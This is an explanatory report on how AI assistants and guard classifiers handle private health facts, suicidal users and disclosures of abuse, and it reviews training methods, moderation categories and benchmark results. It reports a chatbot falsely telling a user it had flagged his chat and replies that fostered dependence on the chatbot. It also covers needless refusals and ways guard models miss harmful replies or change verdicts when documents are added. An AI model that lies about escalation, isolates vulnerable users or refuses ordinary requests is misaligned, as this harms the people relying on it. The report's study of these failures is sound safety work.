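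They had GPT-4 write 729 examples in areas such as healthcare, finance and work. Each example contains a task, such as writing an email, and a mixture of personal facts. Some of the facts are required for the task and others are restricted, but the model being trained doesn't see those labels. It first reasons about which facts are appropriate to share, then writes its answer. A program searches the answer for keywords from both groups and calculates a reward:

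R = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

Suppose Elena wants to book physiotherapy. Her name, her trouble walking and her preferred day are required, while her salary and her divorce are restricted. An answer with all three required facts and no restricted ones earns 1. Adding her salary lowers the score to 1 − ½ = 0.5. Revealing nothing or everything earns 0, so the model can't do well by treating all facts alike. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

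For each task, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Lan (2026) acknowledges in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* that the reward is easy to check but crude. A program that searches for the word "Huntington's" wouldn't penalize an answer that mentions "the brain disease her father died of".

On new examples of the same kind, the share of answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B that contained no restricted facts rose from 46.9 to 75.0 percent, and the share that contained every required fact rose from 62.5 to 67.2 percent. The larger Qwen2.5-14B also gave more answers with no restricted facts, but its share with every required fact fell from 67.2 to 64.1 percent. The percentages fit a test of 64 examples, in which case the fall is a difference of two answers.

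The more demanding test was PrivacyLens, in which a model acts for a user with tools such as email. It measures the leak rate among helpful replies separately, because a model that refuses every request leaks nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction to reason about contextual integrity reduced this rate from 52.4 to 45.7 percent, and training reduced it further to 33.9 percent. Helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 1.99 to 2.08 after training.

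*It Takes Two* (2026) tries to improve on this with complementary self-distillation. A single reward for a whole answer doesn't identify which words were good or bad. Self-distillation instead compares the model, word by word, with a better-informed copy of itself. The paper uses two such copies, or teachers, built from Lan and colleagues' examples.

First, the model sees the correct labels and explains why each fact should or shouldn't be shared. One teacher then receives the reasons for sharing the required facts, and the other receives the reasons for withholding the restricted ones. The student, which is the version being trained, receives neither. As it writes an answer, the method compares its probabilities for each next word with those of both teachers. Training reduces this loss, added up over the answer:

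loss = λ × KL(student ‖ sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) × KL(student ‖ withholding teacher)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight λ is normally 0.5. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. A word is therefore likely only if neither teacher gives it a very low probability. For example, suppose the next word will either reveal Elena's diagnosis or not. If the sharing teacher gives a 50 percent probability to revealing it and the withholding teacher gives 2 percent, the student's target is 12.5 percent, compared with 26 percent for a simple average.

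Using only the withholding teacher made the model more private but less useful, and using only the sharing teacher did the opposite. When the researchers replaced the explanations with bare lists of required and restricted facts, the share of answers from the Qwen3-4B model that got everything right fell from 57.3 to 45.2 percent.

The next table compares PrivacyLens results for the two kinds of training. *It Takes Two* also repeated the reinforcement learning, but with less success than Lan reported.

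| Test and model | Training | Leaks among helpful replies, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan, Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 52.4% → 33.9% | 1.99 → 2.08 |
| Lan, Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 38.9% → 29.4% | 1.05 → 1.18 |
| *It Takes Two*, Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 49.4% → 43.2% | 2.45 → 2.31 |
| *It Takes Two*, Qwen2.5-7B | Self-distillation | 49.4% → 36.7% | 2.45 → 2.42 |
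| *It Takes Two*, Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 35.0% → 32.4% | 1.53 → 1.27 |
| *It Takes Two*, Llama-3.1-8B | Self-distillation | 35.0% → 26.5% | 1.53 → 1.43 |

In *It Takes Two*, self-distillation clearly beats reinforcement learning. It looks less impressive next to Lan's original results, but the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because different models judged helpfulness. Both methods seem to reduce leaks, but it's too early to say how much better one is than the other.

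*It Takes Two* overstates its results when it describes them as privacy without loss of utility. On the test with synthetic examples, four of the seven models included every required fact less often. Olmo-3-7B-Think did so in 58.6 percent of its answers, down from 68.5 percent. On PrivacyLens, helpfulness fell slightly for three models and rose for four.

The result most relevant to patients comes from CIMemories, where the same fact can be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. After 48 tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had revealed about 26 percent of the facts to a wrong recipient without either training method, about 21 percent with reinforcement learning and under 5 percent with self-distillation. This suggests the model learned more than a fixed list of sensitive topics. But a model could also lower this figure by writing less, so it is also necessary to check how many necessary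 facts the messages contained.

### Why consent isn't enough

A simpler rule would be to let patients decide. If Elena agrees to a disclosure, the assistant makes it, and otherwise it doesn't. This rule gives the right answer in all five flows, and it leaves the decision to the person who has to live with the consequences.

It can be hard to tell what the patient agreed to. She wanted an explanation of her test result, and she may also have left the assistant's memory switched on months ago. Treating that setting as consent to use her diagnosis in every later message would be a very broad reading of it. Consent can also be less free than it looks. Taheri and colleagues note that disabled people often disclose because they can't get usable help otherwise.

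A bigger difficulty is that Elena's diagnosis also reveals something about her son's health. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease usually has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. When Elena publishes her result under her own name, people who know her son can learn that he is at risk, which he may not want them to know and may not want to know himself. US law generally forbids employers and health insurers to use genetic information, including family medical history, against him, but the main federal law on genetic discrimination doesn't cover life insurance.

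Requiring consent from everyone affected would be worse. Elena would need her son's permission to talk to her own neurologist, and he could stop her from getting treatment. He would need hers before asking an assistant, "My mother has Huntington's. Should I get tested?" A filter that allowed users to discuss only their own diagnoses would also block that question, even though his mother's diagnosis is the reason he needs advice.

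Sometimes a relative needs the information and the patient refuses to share it. In 2020, England's High Court ruled on a case involving a man with Huntington's disease who hadn't let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter. She later learned that she had inherited the disease. The court held that the clinicians had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality, but hadn't breached it. An assistant shouldn't take this as permission to contact a user's relatives. It can't examine anyone or verify who is related to whom, and nobody has given it the job of informing relatives. But it could tell Elena that her result matters to her son and help her work out how to raise it with him.

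Lan and colleagues' training examples treat consent as only one of several possible conditions on sharing information, alongside confidentiality and sharing no more than the task requires. When Elena's son asks about testing, the assistant can use his mother's diagnosis in its answer without her permission, because he needs it for a decision about his own health. If the assistant saves anything for later, "has a family history of Huntington's disease" would usually be enough, without her name or her 44 repeats.

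## Users who say they want to die

A user who types "There's no point in going on" may be in danger and should be offered help. An assistant that writes the same sentence to someone who has asked whether life is worth living puts that person in danger, so its message should never reach them. Both messages fit the label "self-harm content", so a system that records only that label lacks the information it needs to choose a response.

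Mistakes about the user's message also differ greatly in how much harm they do. If an assistant takes a joke about a dull meeting for despair, the user gets an unnecessary question and perhaps a helpline number, but if it misses a sincere statement, someone who might have accepted help could die. If a miss is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.2 percent. If it responded by sending the police to the user's home, false alarms would do far more damage and the threshold would need to be much higher.

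Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that each week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people. A detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million wrongly. It would be reasonable for an assistant to ask all of them whether they are safe, but not to ban them all.

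### What the categories separate

OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that divides self-harm, including eating disorders, into three categories. The current wording in OpenAI's documentation is as follows:

- *self-harm* covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts
- *self-harm/intent* covers content "where the speaker expresses that they are engaging or intend to engage" in them
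- *self-harm/instructions* covers content that encourages people to perform them, or gives instructions or advice on how

This improves on a single label because a developer can answer messages in the second category and block replies in the third. But the first category still groups a message urging suicide with a novel that depicts one. The second, read literally, leaves out "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up", because the speaker states no intention. It is also unclear how the second category applies to a mother who pastes in her son's message and asks what to do. Her son may be in danger, and an assistant that asked whether she was thinking of suicide would have mistaken her for the person who wrote the message.

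OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, with 1 as a perfect score. In tests from September 2024, the model scored 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The score for instructions may be lower partly because they were rare in the test data, and high precision is harder to reach for rare categories.

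OpenAI warns that a safe reply can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. Suicide-prevention courses teach people to ask directly about suicide, and a developer who blocked every flagged reply might block that question.

Most earlier research on suicidal posts estimated the danger to the person posting. In *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) instead sorted posts by the danger to readers and gave each category its own action. A moderator reviews anything the software places in the top three categories before the action is taken.

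| Category | What it covers | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Posts that actively encourage or assist suicide | Report to the police and the website |
| Harmful | Legal posts that clearly tend to cause suicide or self-harm | Report to the website |
| Potentially harmful | Posts that may trigger some readers and help others | The moderator decides whether to report to the website |
| Harmless | Prevention messages and neutral information | None |
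| Unrelated | Everything else | None |

"Illegal" refers to South Korean law, which has banned such posts since 2019. Reporting a post to the website means asking for its removal. Medical experts applied the scheme to 452 Korean posts. The largest group, with 163 posts, was "potentially harmful", a gray area that includes vivid personal accounts and memorial pages. Using English translations of the posts, GPT-4 reached F1 scores of 0.66 for illegal posts and 0.77 for harmful ones.

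None of these actions offers the author any help. If someone posts a goodbye to their friends, a moderator using this scheme can ask the website to delete it or leave it alone. Park and colleagues deliberately left the author's risk to other research, but a platform has to consider the risks to both the author and readers. It can hide the post from vulnerable readers and still contact the person who wrote it.

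### When the user declines help

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), current laws and testing frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses. Refusals are likely, since only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it, and those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

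In September 2026, researchers tested 17 chatbots from eight companies, using 150 scripted conversations for each. The script had 15 opening messages adapted from a standard clinical scale, five at each of three levels of severity. From mildest to most severe, the levels were a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide (such as "I have thought about killing myself"), and a stated intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the chat, the user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until the chatbot stopped making recommendations or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

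Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7 percent had one in the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. But Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Severity made much less difference, with averages of 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to die, 3.3 after active thoughts and 4.3 after a stated intention. After the change of subject, chatbots returned to the referral more often when severity was greater, in 40, 53 and 68 percent of conversations respectively.

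Persistence by itself is a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice but asked about the user's safety in only 2 percent of its replies to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its replies to refusals, and it recommended outside help again in 76 percent of conversations after the subject changed. The measure also exaggerates some differences, because the script moved on after the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that would have mentioned the helpline again one message later got the same score as one that would never have mentioned it again.

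In all five chatbots tested, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner than the version just before it. The average number of refusals fell by about half for the two OpenAI models. It changed little for the others, because the Claude models started near zero and Gemini Flash started near ten. The first two columns of percentages in this table cover replies to refusals.

| Older → newer version | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Conversations with a referral after the subject changed |
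|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | 99.9% → 99.6% | 2.0% → 5.1% | 99.3% → 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 → GPT-6 Sol | 89.5% → 82.6% | 97.4% → 97.0% | 78.7% → 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 → GPT-6 Luna | 94.5% → 78.1% | 97.0% → 99.2% | 89.3% → 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 20.4% → 12.2% | 97.2% → 99.4% | 36.7% → 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 13.0% → 2.6% | 90.7% → 100.0% | 58.7% → 76.0% |

Nepal and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody should assume a newer version is safer. But these figures don't show that newer versions are generally worse either. Four of the five newer versions asked about safety more often than their predecessors, and two returned to the referral more often. GPT-6 Luna is the most worrying because it made fewer referrals both before and after the change of subject.

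Courses for laypeople teach them to find out what stops someone from getting help and to work on that, but only 173 of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help (2 percent) asked about such obstacles. A user who won't call a helpline may fear that calling will put them in hospital, and repeating the number doesn't address that fear. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, whereas the courses aim to connect the person to somebody else.

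The study can't show which replies save lives, because no real people took part. The scripted user had no age or history and never softened. The researchers also used the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that companies may add to their apps.

### Refusing to talk, and talking too long

A company could avoid bad replies by having the chatbot end the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that this causes a harm of its own, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". An isolated person confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and comes to trust it. Then a safety rule makes the chatbot switch to a script such as "I can't continue this conversation". The user experiences this as rejection when they most need support, and may become less willing to confide in anyone.

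The argument is mainly conceptual. It borrows from research on therapy, where a therapist who suddenly ends treatment is considered to have abandoned the client. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, so the comparison only suggests what might happen. Their main example is one anonymous user's post on the social network RedNote, and they describe their proposal as a hypothesis to test. The participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* did experience refusals as a rupture, which supports the first half of the argument. It is still unknown whether refusals make people less likely to seek help afterwards.

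One proposal is to use a gradual transition instead of a script. The chatbot explains its limits early, acknowledges the user's distress and says in plain language why it can't continue with a topic. It then offers a few safe options, such as drafting a message to a trusted person or planning a call to a helpline. That sounds kinder than a script, but someone in immediate danger needs the crisis number straight away. The chatbot also ends by inviting the user to come back and continue, which could make them rely on it more.

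That worry is serious because, in two widely reported deaths, ChatGPT had kept talking. Adam Raine, a teenager, had told ChatGPT about his brother. According to court records quoted by PolitiFact, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "Still listening. Still your friend." He died by suicide seven months later, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The reply doesn't encourage self-harm, depict it or explain how to do it, so a filter based on the three moderation categories would probably let it through, even though it could have discouraged him from talking to his brother.

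Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. NPR reports that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know how bad things were before she died in February 2025. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk.

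Neither case proves that a chatbot caused a death. Someone who confides only in software may already have been unable to tell anyone else. But Rottenberg's case shows that a chatbot can make the referral California now requires and still leave the user to act on it alone.

### Too many chats for people to read

The obvious way to involve a human is to have company staff read the chats that software flags. OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for suicidal users, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of New York Times reporting. OpenAI later said that if a user plans to hurt someone else, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If a user expresses suicidal intent, the company said, ChatGPT is trained to direct them to professional help,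 including 988 in the US and Samaritans in the UK.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Spending five minutes a week on each of 1.35 million people would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. The reviewers would also have to read each chat within minutes to help someone who intends to act that night.

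Users may also believe that someone is reading when nobody is. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a distressed man named Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. His case involved delusions, but a suicidal user who believed the same claim might wait for help that nobody had sent.

Alerting a teenager's parents brings in a person without the company having to provide one. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this safeguard failed too. Even if the alerts were reliable, they could go to an abusive parent.

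### Changing the reply

Deleting a suicidal user's message leaves them in the same danger and, as with deleting survivors' accounts, may teach them not to mention it again. When a system detects such a message, it is usually better to reply differently than to delete it. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was already using a router to direct sensitive conversations in real time, so detecting distress can change which model answers.

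Detection can also change how the assistant interprets what the user says later. "How do I write a will?" is a routine question from most people, but it is alarming from someone who said last night that they wanted to die. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries that carry such context forward. It reports that they improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether that means a rise from, say, 50 to about 70 percent or from 10 to about 14 percent.

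If an assistant's own draft endorses suicide, by contrast, the software should stop it before the user reads it, which requires a separate check on assistant messages. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only when the full reply is finished, so an app that displays text as the model generates it may show a dangerous sentence before the check is complete. Holding each reply until then avoids this but adds a short delay.

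The app then needs to show something else, because a blank space or a policy notice would be the abrupt refusal that Ni and Yang describe. The app could ask whether the user is safe right now, give a local crisis line, and ask what makes calling it difficult. If the user had asked for instructions, the assistant would still withhold them, but it could keep talking about why the user wanted them.

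## Safety classifiers that judge users and assistants separately

Many companies screen chats with a guard model, a classifier that checks messages to and from an assistant against a written safety policy. Toxicity classifiers for social media usually get only the text. A guard model also gets the sender's role, which shows whether the user or the assistant wrote the message but not who the user is. It can therefore allow a user to write something that the assistant shouldn't.

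### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Meta's Llama Guard introduced the split between the two roles. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, believed they were the first to treat the moderation of user messages and of assistant messages as separate tasks. Their reason was that users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, so the risks differ. A check works like this:

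1. The app sends the guard a policy, which is a numbered list of categories with a description of what is unsafe in each.
2. It adds the conversation, with every message labeled as the user's or the assistant's.
3. It adds an instruction that names the side to judge and the format of the answer.
4. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the categories that the message violates.
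5. The app decides what to do, for example to block the message or replace it with a refusal.

An app can run the same safety classifier on the user's message before the assistant sees it and again on the assistant's reply, and only the instruction has to change.

A guard also gives the app a score. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a message violates the policy, and its score compares the probabilities of those two words:

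score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.33. An app with a threshold of 0.5 would let the message through, and an app with a threshold of 0.1 would block it.

To train Llama Guard, Meta took 13,997 opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and had one of its models write a reply to each. Some replies cooperated and others refused. Meta's in-house testers labeled the message and the reply separately. In some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that Llama Guard would learn to apply the policy it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm.

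### A different rule for each role

Llama Guard used the same list of categories for users and assistants. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a classifier whose policy depends on the role. For example, a user's prompt "shall not contain or seek generation of" hateful content, while the chatbot "shall not generate" it.

Identical text can therefore get different verdicts depending on who wrote it. "How do I build a pipe bomb?" breaks the rule for users because it seeks dangerous content. If the assistant wrote the same sentence, perhaps to check that it had understood, it would not have given any instructions. Assistants sometimes repeat what users write. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) records a reply that copied the user's message almost word for word and added a comma.

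Guards don't always make this distinction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses another guard, WildGuard, to grade replies, and notes that its "harmful" label also covers replies that only repeat the request.

The word "contain" in the user's rule causes a different problem. Read literally, the rule forbids a woman from pasting in a hateful letter from her neighbor and asking how to report him, even though she isn't seeking hateful content.

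Someone also has to decide whether to treat a text as the user's or the chatbot's. ShieldGemma's developers tested it on web texts that neither a user nor a chatbot had written. They entered each text as the chatbot's reply to an empty message, so the stricter wording for users never applied.

### Three labels for each exchange

Classifying a reply as harmful or harmless doesn't show whether the assistant helped. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The refusal "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence" is harmless, and so is the correct command. A developer who wants to find needless refusals therefore has to label refusals separately.

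WildGuard therefore labels each exchange by whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. The table applies these labels to the four combinations of safe and harmful messages. The second row is Llama Guard's example, and the fifth is a case that these labels handle badly.

| User's message | Assistant's reply | Request harmful | Refusal | Reply harmful |
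|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to buy a tiger in America | Explains the permits | No | No | No |
| Asks how to buy a tiger in America | Suggests stealing one from a zoo | No | No | Yes |
| Asks how to steal a tiger from a zoo | Declines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks how to steal a tiger from a zoo | Explains how to get past the keepers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says her boyfriend held a knife to her throat, and asks if it's normal that she can't stop shaking | Says that he assaulted her, that shaking is common, and asks if she is safe now | No | No | No |

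Checking only the user's message would miss the stolen tiger in the second row. Checking only the reply would catch it, but would miss that the user in the third row had asked for help with a crime. An operator might want to know about that request if the same user went on to ask 40 similar questions.

In the fifth row, a guard could easily wrongly flag both messages because they mention violence. If it gets all three labels right, the result is "No, No, No", the same as for the tiger permits. The result would also be the same if the assistant had recommended breathing exercises and ignored the boyfriend. The labels record whether anyone wrote something forbidden, so they can't show that the user may be in danger or whether the assistant noticed.

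Under Llama Guard's original policy, if a person expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counted as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". The verdict on the assistant therefore depended on the user's condition. The rule was also crude, because a reply that asked "Are you safe right now?" would fail unless it included a link, even if the assistant had just given one. The published definition for Llama Guard 3 and 4 drops the requirement and covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm.

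Some newer guards combine the labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional rule that marks a reply as safe whenever the guard detects a refusal. The rule would fail on a reply that begins "I can't help with that" and then explains how people usually do it. Zaratiana and colleagues say their rules can't reduce the share of harmful texts the guard catches, but this one can, because it changes "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The version that produced their main results appears to leave this rule out.

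### Judging the reply by the request

A safety classifier that judges a reply normally receives the request too. It often needs that context, since "Sure, here is the recipe" could introduce instructions for making a cake or a nerve agent. But it may then judge the request again instead of the reply.

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested for this with a benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They used Llama Guard 3 to label requests and replies, first giving it the request along with each reply it judged. The rows below give the correct labels.

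| Correct labels | Both labels right | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request, safe reply | 87% | Not broken down |
| Harmful request, harmful reply | 55% | 25% both labeled safe, 16% only the reply labeled safe, 4% only the request labeled safe |
| Harmful request, safe reply | At most 55% | 41% both labeled safe, 4% both labeled harmful |
| Safe request, harmful reply | Under 1% | Often both labeled safe |

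The guard then judged each reply with the request hidden. When a harmful request had received a safe reply, the guard labeled both harmful in 1 percent of cases, down from 4 percent. When both were harmful, it flagged the request but passed the reply in 26 percent of cases, up from 16 percent.

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that a harmful request pushes the guard to flag the reply without analyzing it carefully. The figures fit that explanation, but this effect usually helped. If both kinds of exchange were equally common, seeing the request would prevent about ten misses of this kind for every three false positives it added. Hiding the request would be a poor remedy for this guard, because its main fault was flagging too little. The usual threshold of 0.5 may partly explain that fault, since Llama Guard 3 balanced precision and recall best at around 0.1.

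The scoring may partly explain the very poor result in the last row. The benchmark labels texts "sensitive" when annotators disagreed about them, and the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe but sensitive replies as harmful. If a request and its reply were both sensitive, a guard that gave them the same verdict would always get one of them wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from a guard that Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built in *HaloGuard 2.0* to check replies as the assistant writes them. The guard estimates the chance of harm after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

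An early version of the guard correctly judged only 13.9 percent of matched pairs, in which the same request gets one safe reply and one harmful reply. Tossing a coin for each reply would get 25 percent. A guard that uses only the request gives both replies the same verdict, so it gets every pair wrong, and this one evidently came close to that. It tended to react at or near the first token, before the reply had any content, even when the reply was a refusal or an educational answer.

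The training data had contributed to this. Of the 144,721 harmful replies, about 98 percent were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without using the rest. Lenin and colleagues wrote another 106,043 replies that targeted the guard's mistakes. About half were harmful, and about half of those began harmlessly. The researchers trained a second version on these replies and averaged its weights with those of the first. Average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 percent, and false positives fell by 38 percent.

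The early guard's behavior would be especially bad for the woman with the violent boyfriend. If it misclassified her message as a harmful request, it would cut off the assistant's answer at the first word, even if the rest would have been supportive.

### Text that nobody in the chat wrote

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, and some software pastes these documents into the user's message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. The study added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. It compared the verdicts of five guards with and without the passages, first on the requests and then on 54,179 replies.

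On average, the guards changed their verdict on 10.9 percent of the requests (3 to 24 percent for individual guards) and 8.4 percent of the replies (5 to 15 percent). About 72 percent of the changes on requests and 64 percent of those on replies turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, although the reply figure comes from only 150 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

Adding a single passage was enough to cause most of the changes in verdict, so the length of the text probably isn't the main reason. Randomly chosen passages also had an effect. How reliably a guard judged users' requests was a poor predictor of how reliably it judged assistants' replies. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often on requests, while OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B did so most often on replies. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt that warned the guard about the added text helped much.

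The role label in this test was misleading as well as incomplete, because the passages were in the user's message but Wikipedia's editors had written them. A threat that a user pastes into a chat is similar. Most of the experiments used harmful requests, so the headline rates don't measure how often a pasted threat would make a guard flag a harmless question. But the verdicts on harmless requests also changed when She and colleagues added documents to them.

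### How well current guards perform

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 guards on English and Chinese exchanges. The table gives F1 scores in percent for some of these guards.

| Guard | User requests | Final replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 66.0 |
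| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 57.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on requests. Most did worst on the reasoning that some models write before their final reply, which can contain dangerous details even when the reply is a refusal. The guards were also bad at identifying the words that justified their verdicts. When Wu and colleagues asked them to do this, even the best guard's answers overlapped very little with the passages annotators chose.

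The scores for requests may overstate how well the guards detect harm. The harmful requests came from a collection of deliberate attacks and the safe ones from ordinary conversations with chatbots, so a guard can separate many of them by their style.

Scores also vary a lot between benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 averages 82.5 percent on the five sets of requests that Zaratiana and colleagues used, 16 points higher than in *TRACE*. One likely reason is that each benchmark defines harm differently, and its definition may not match the one a guard learned. WildGuard's human annotators also disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.55 for requests and 0.50 for replies. All these guards are fairly small, open models, and large AI companies' private classifiers may do better.

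None of this shows how guards classify messages from people who describe harm done to them. The usual benchmarks may contain some of these disclosures, because several draw on real conversations, but none seems to label them or score them separately. The most relevant test is XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. WildGuard's developers list XSTest's ten types of request, which include words with two meanings, historical events and questions about fictional people's privacy, but not users' reports of harm done to them. A guard could therefore flag every such report and still score almost as well on these benchmarks.

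### Knowing the role without knowing the person

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, looked for disclosures in the categories themselves. They went through 174 categories from 17 guards, benchmarks and policies, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Of these, 144 had definitions clear enough to classify:

- 104 described the content of the model's output
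- 25 described what the user intended
- 15 described the user's own condition or the effects on the user

None of the 15 covered harm that another person was doing to the user. Ten covered harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependence on it. Two mentioned users who disclose things about themselves, but only as a privacy risk. A child safety benchmark had a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition was about what the model mustn't say.

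The count of 104 overstates how much these systems focus on the assistant. It includes all six categories of Perspective API, which scores comments by people, and all of ShieldGemma's, which also apply to users. The finding that a category is missing is more solid because it doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the rest.

They also sent five invented messages from children to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child asks for homework help and mentions trouble at home in passing. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognized the abuse when a child described what was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret.

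Five messages are too few to establish Egal and Taskin's claim that the chatbots recognize only what existing safety categories cover. The message about the friend was also the most explicit, which may be why the chatbots noticed it. The two researchers scored the replies separately and at first disagreed about all six replies to that message but no others.

The missing category matters because, for a message like the one about the knife, a guard has to determine both which role wrote it and how the person in that role relates to what it describes. The app supplies the role, which is "user" no matter which person typed the message. The sender may be the woman herself, or her sister, who has copied it from a text and wants to know how to help. It could also be a screenwriter trying out dialogue, or even the boyfriend, who wants to see what an assistant would tell her.

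The guard can classify the message about the knife correctly without answering the second question, because the request is harmless whoever makes it. The answer matters more for the assistant's reply, because the sister needs different advice. A reclaimed slur is harder for the guard to classify, because the correct verdict can depend on who is writing.

An operator can give the guard some of the missing information through the policy. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested guards on policies for unusual settings, such as games that allow slurs and legal work that requires graphic descriptions. WildGuard, trained on one fixed idea of harm, had an F1 of 0.755. An ordinary Llama model with no such safety training scored 0.822, and reached 0.882 after they trained it to reason about WildGuard's examples before giving a verdict. A charity for survivors could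 use such a guard with a policy that permits graphic accounts of abuse. The policy would indicate who is likely to be writing, which should prevent many false positives. It wouldn't identify individual writers, so an abuser using the charity's site would benefit from the same leniency.

Adding a label for disclosures of abuse would be hard. Children often complain that a parent yelled at them, and a sensitive detector would flag thousands of these complaints. Looking for disclosures also means inspecting what children say in private. Egal and Taskin point out that the guards they audited respond to a flag by blocking, filtering or refusing, which would help an abused child as little as it helps a suicidal user.

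*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health support app in which a separate classifier checks users' messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. A fast model first picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower one then removes the false alarms. When the risk is high enough, Ash directs the user to a crisis line. A label for people who report abuse could likewise prompt the assistant to ask an open question, such as "What happened last night?", which would also be reasonable to ask a child whose father had only yelled.

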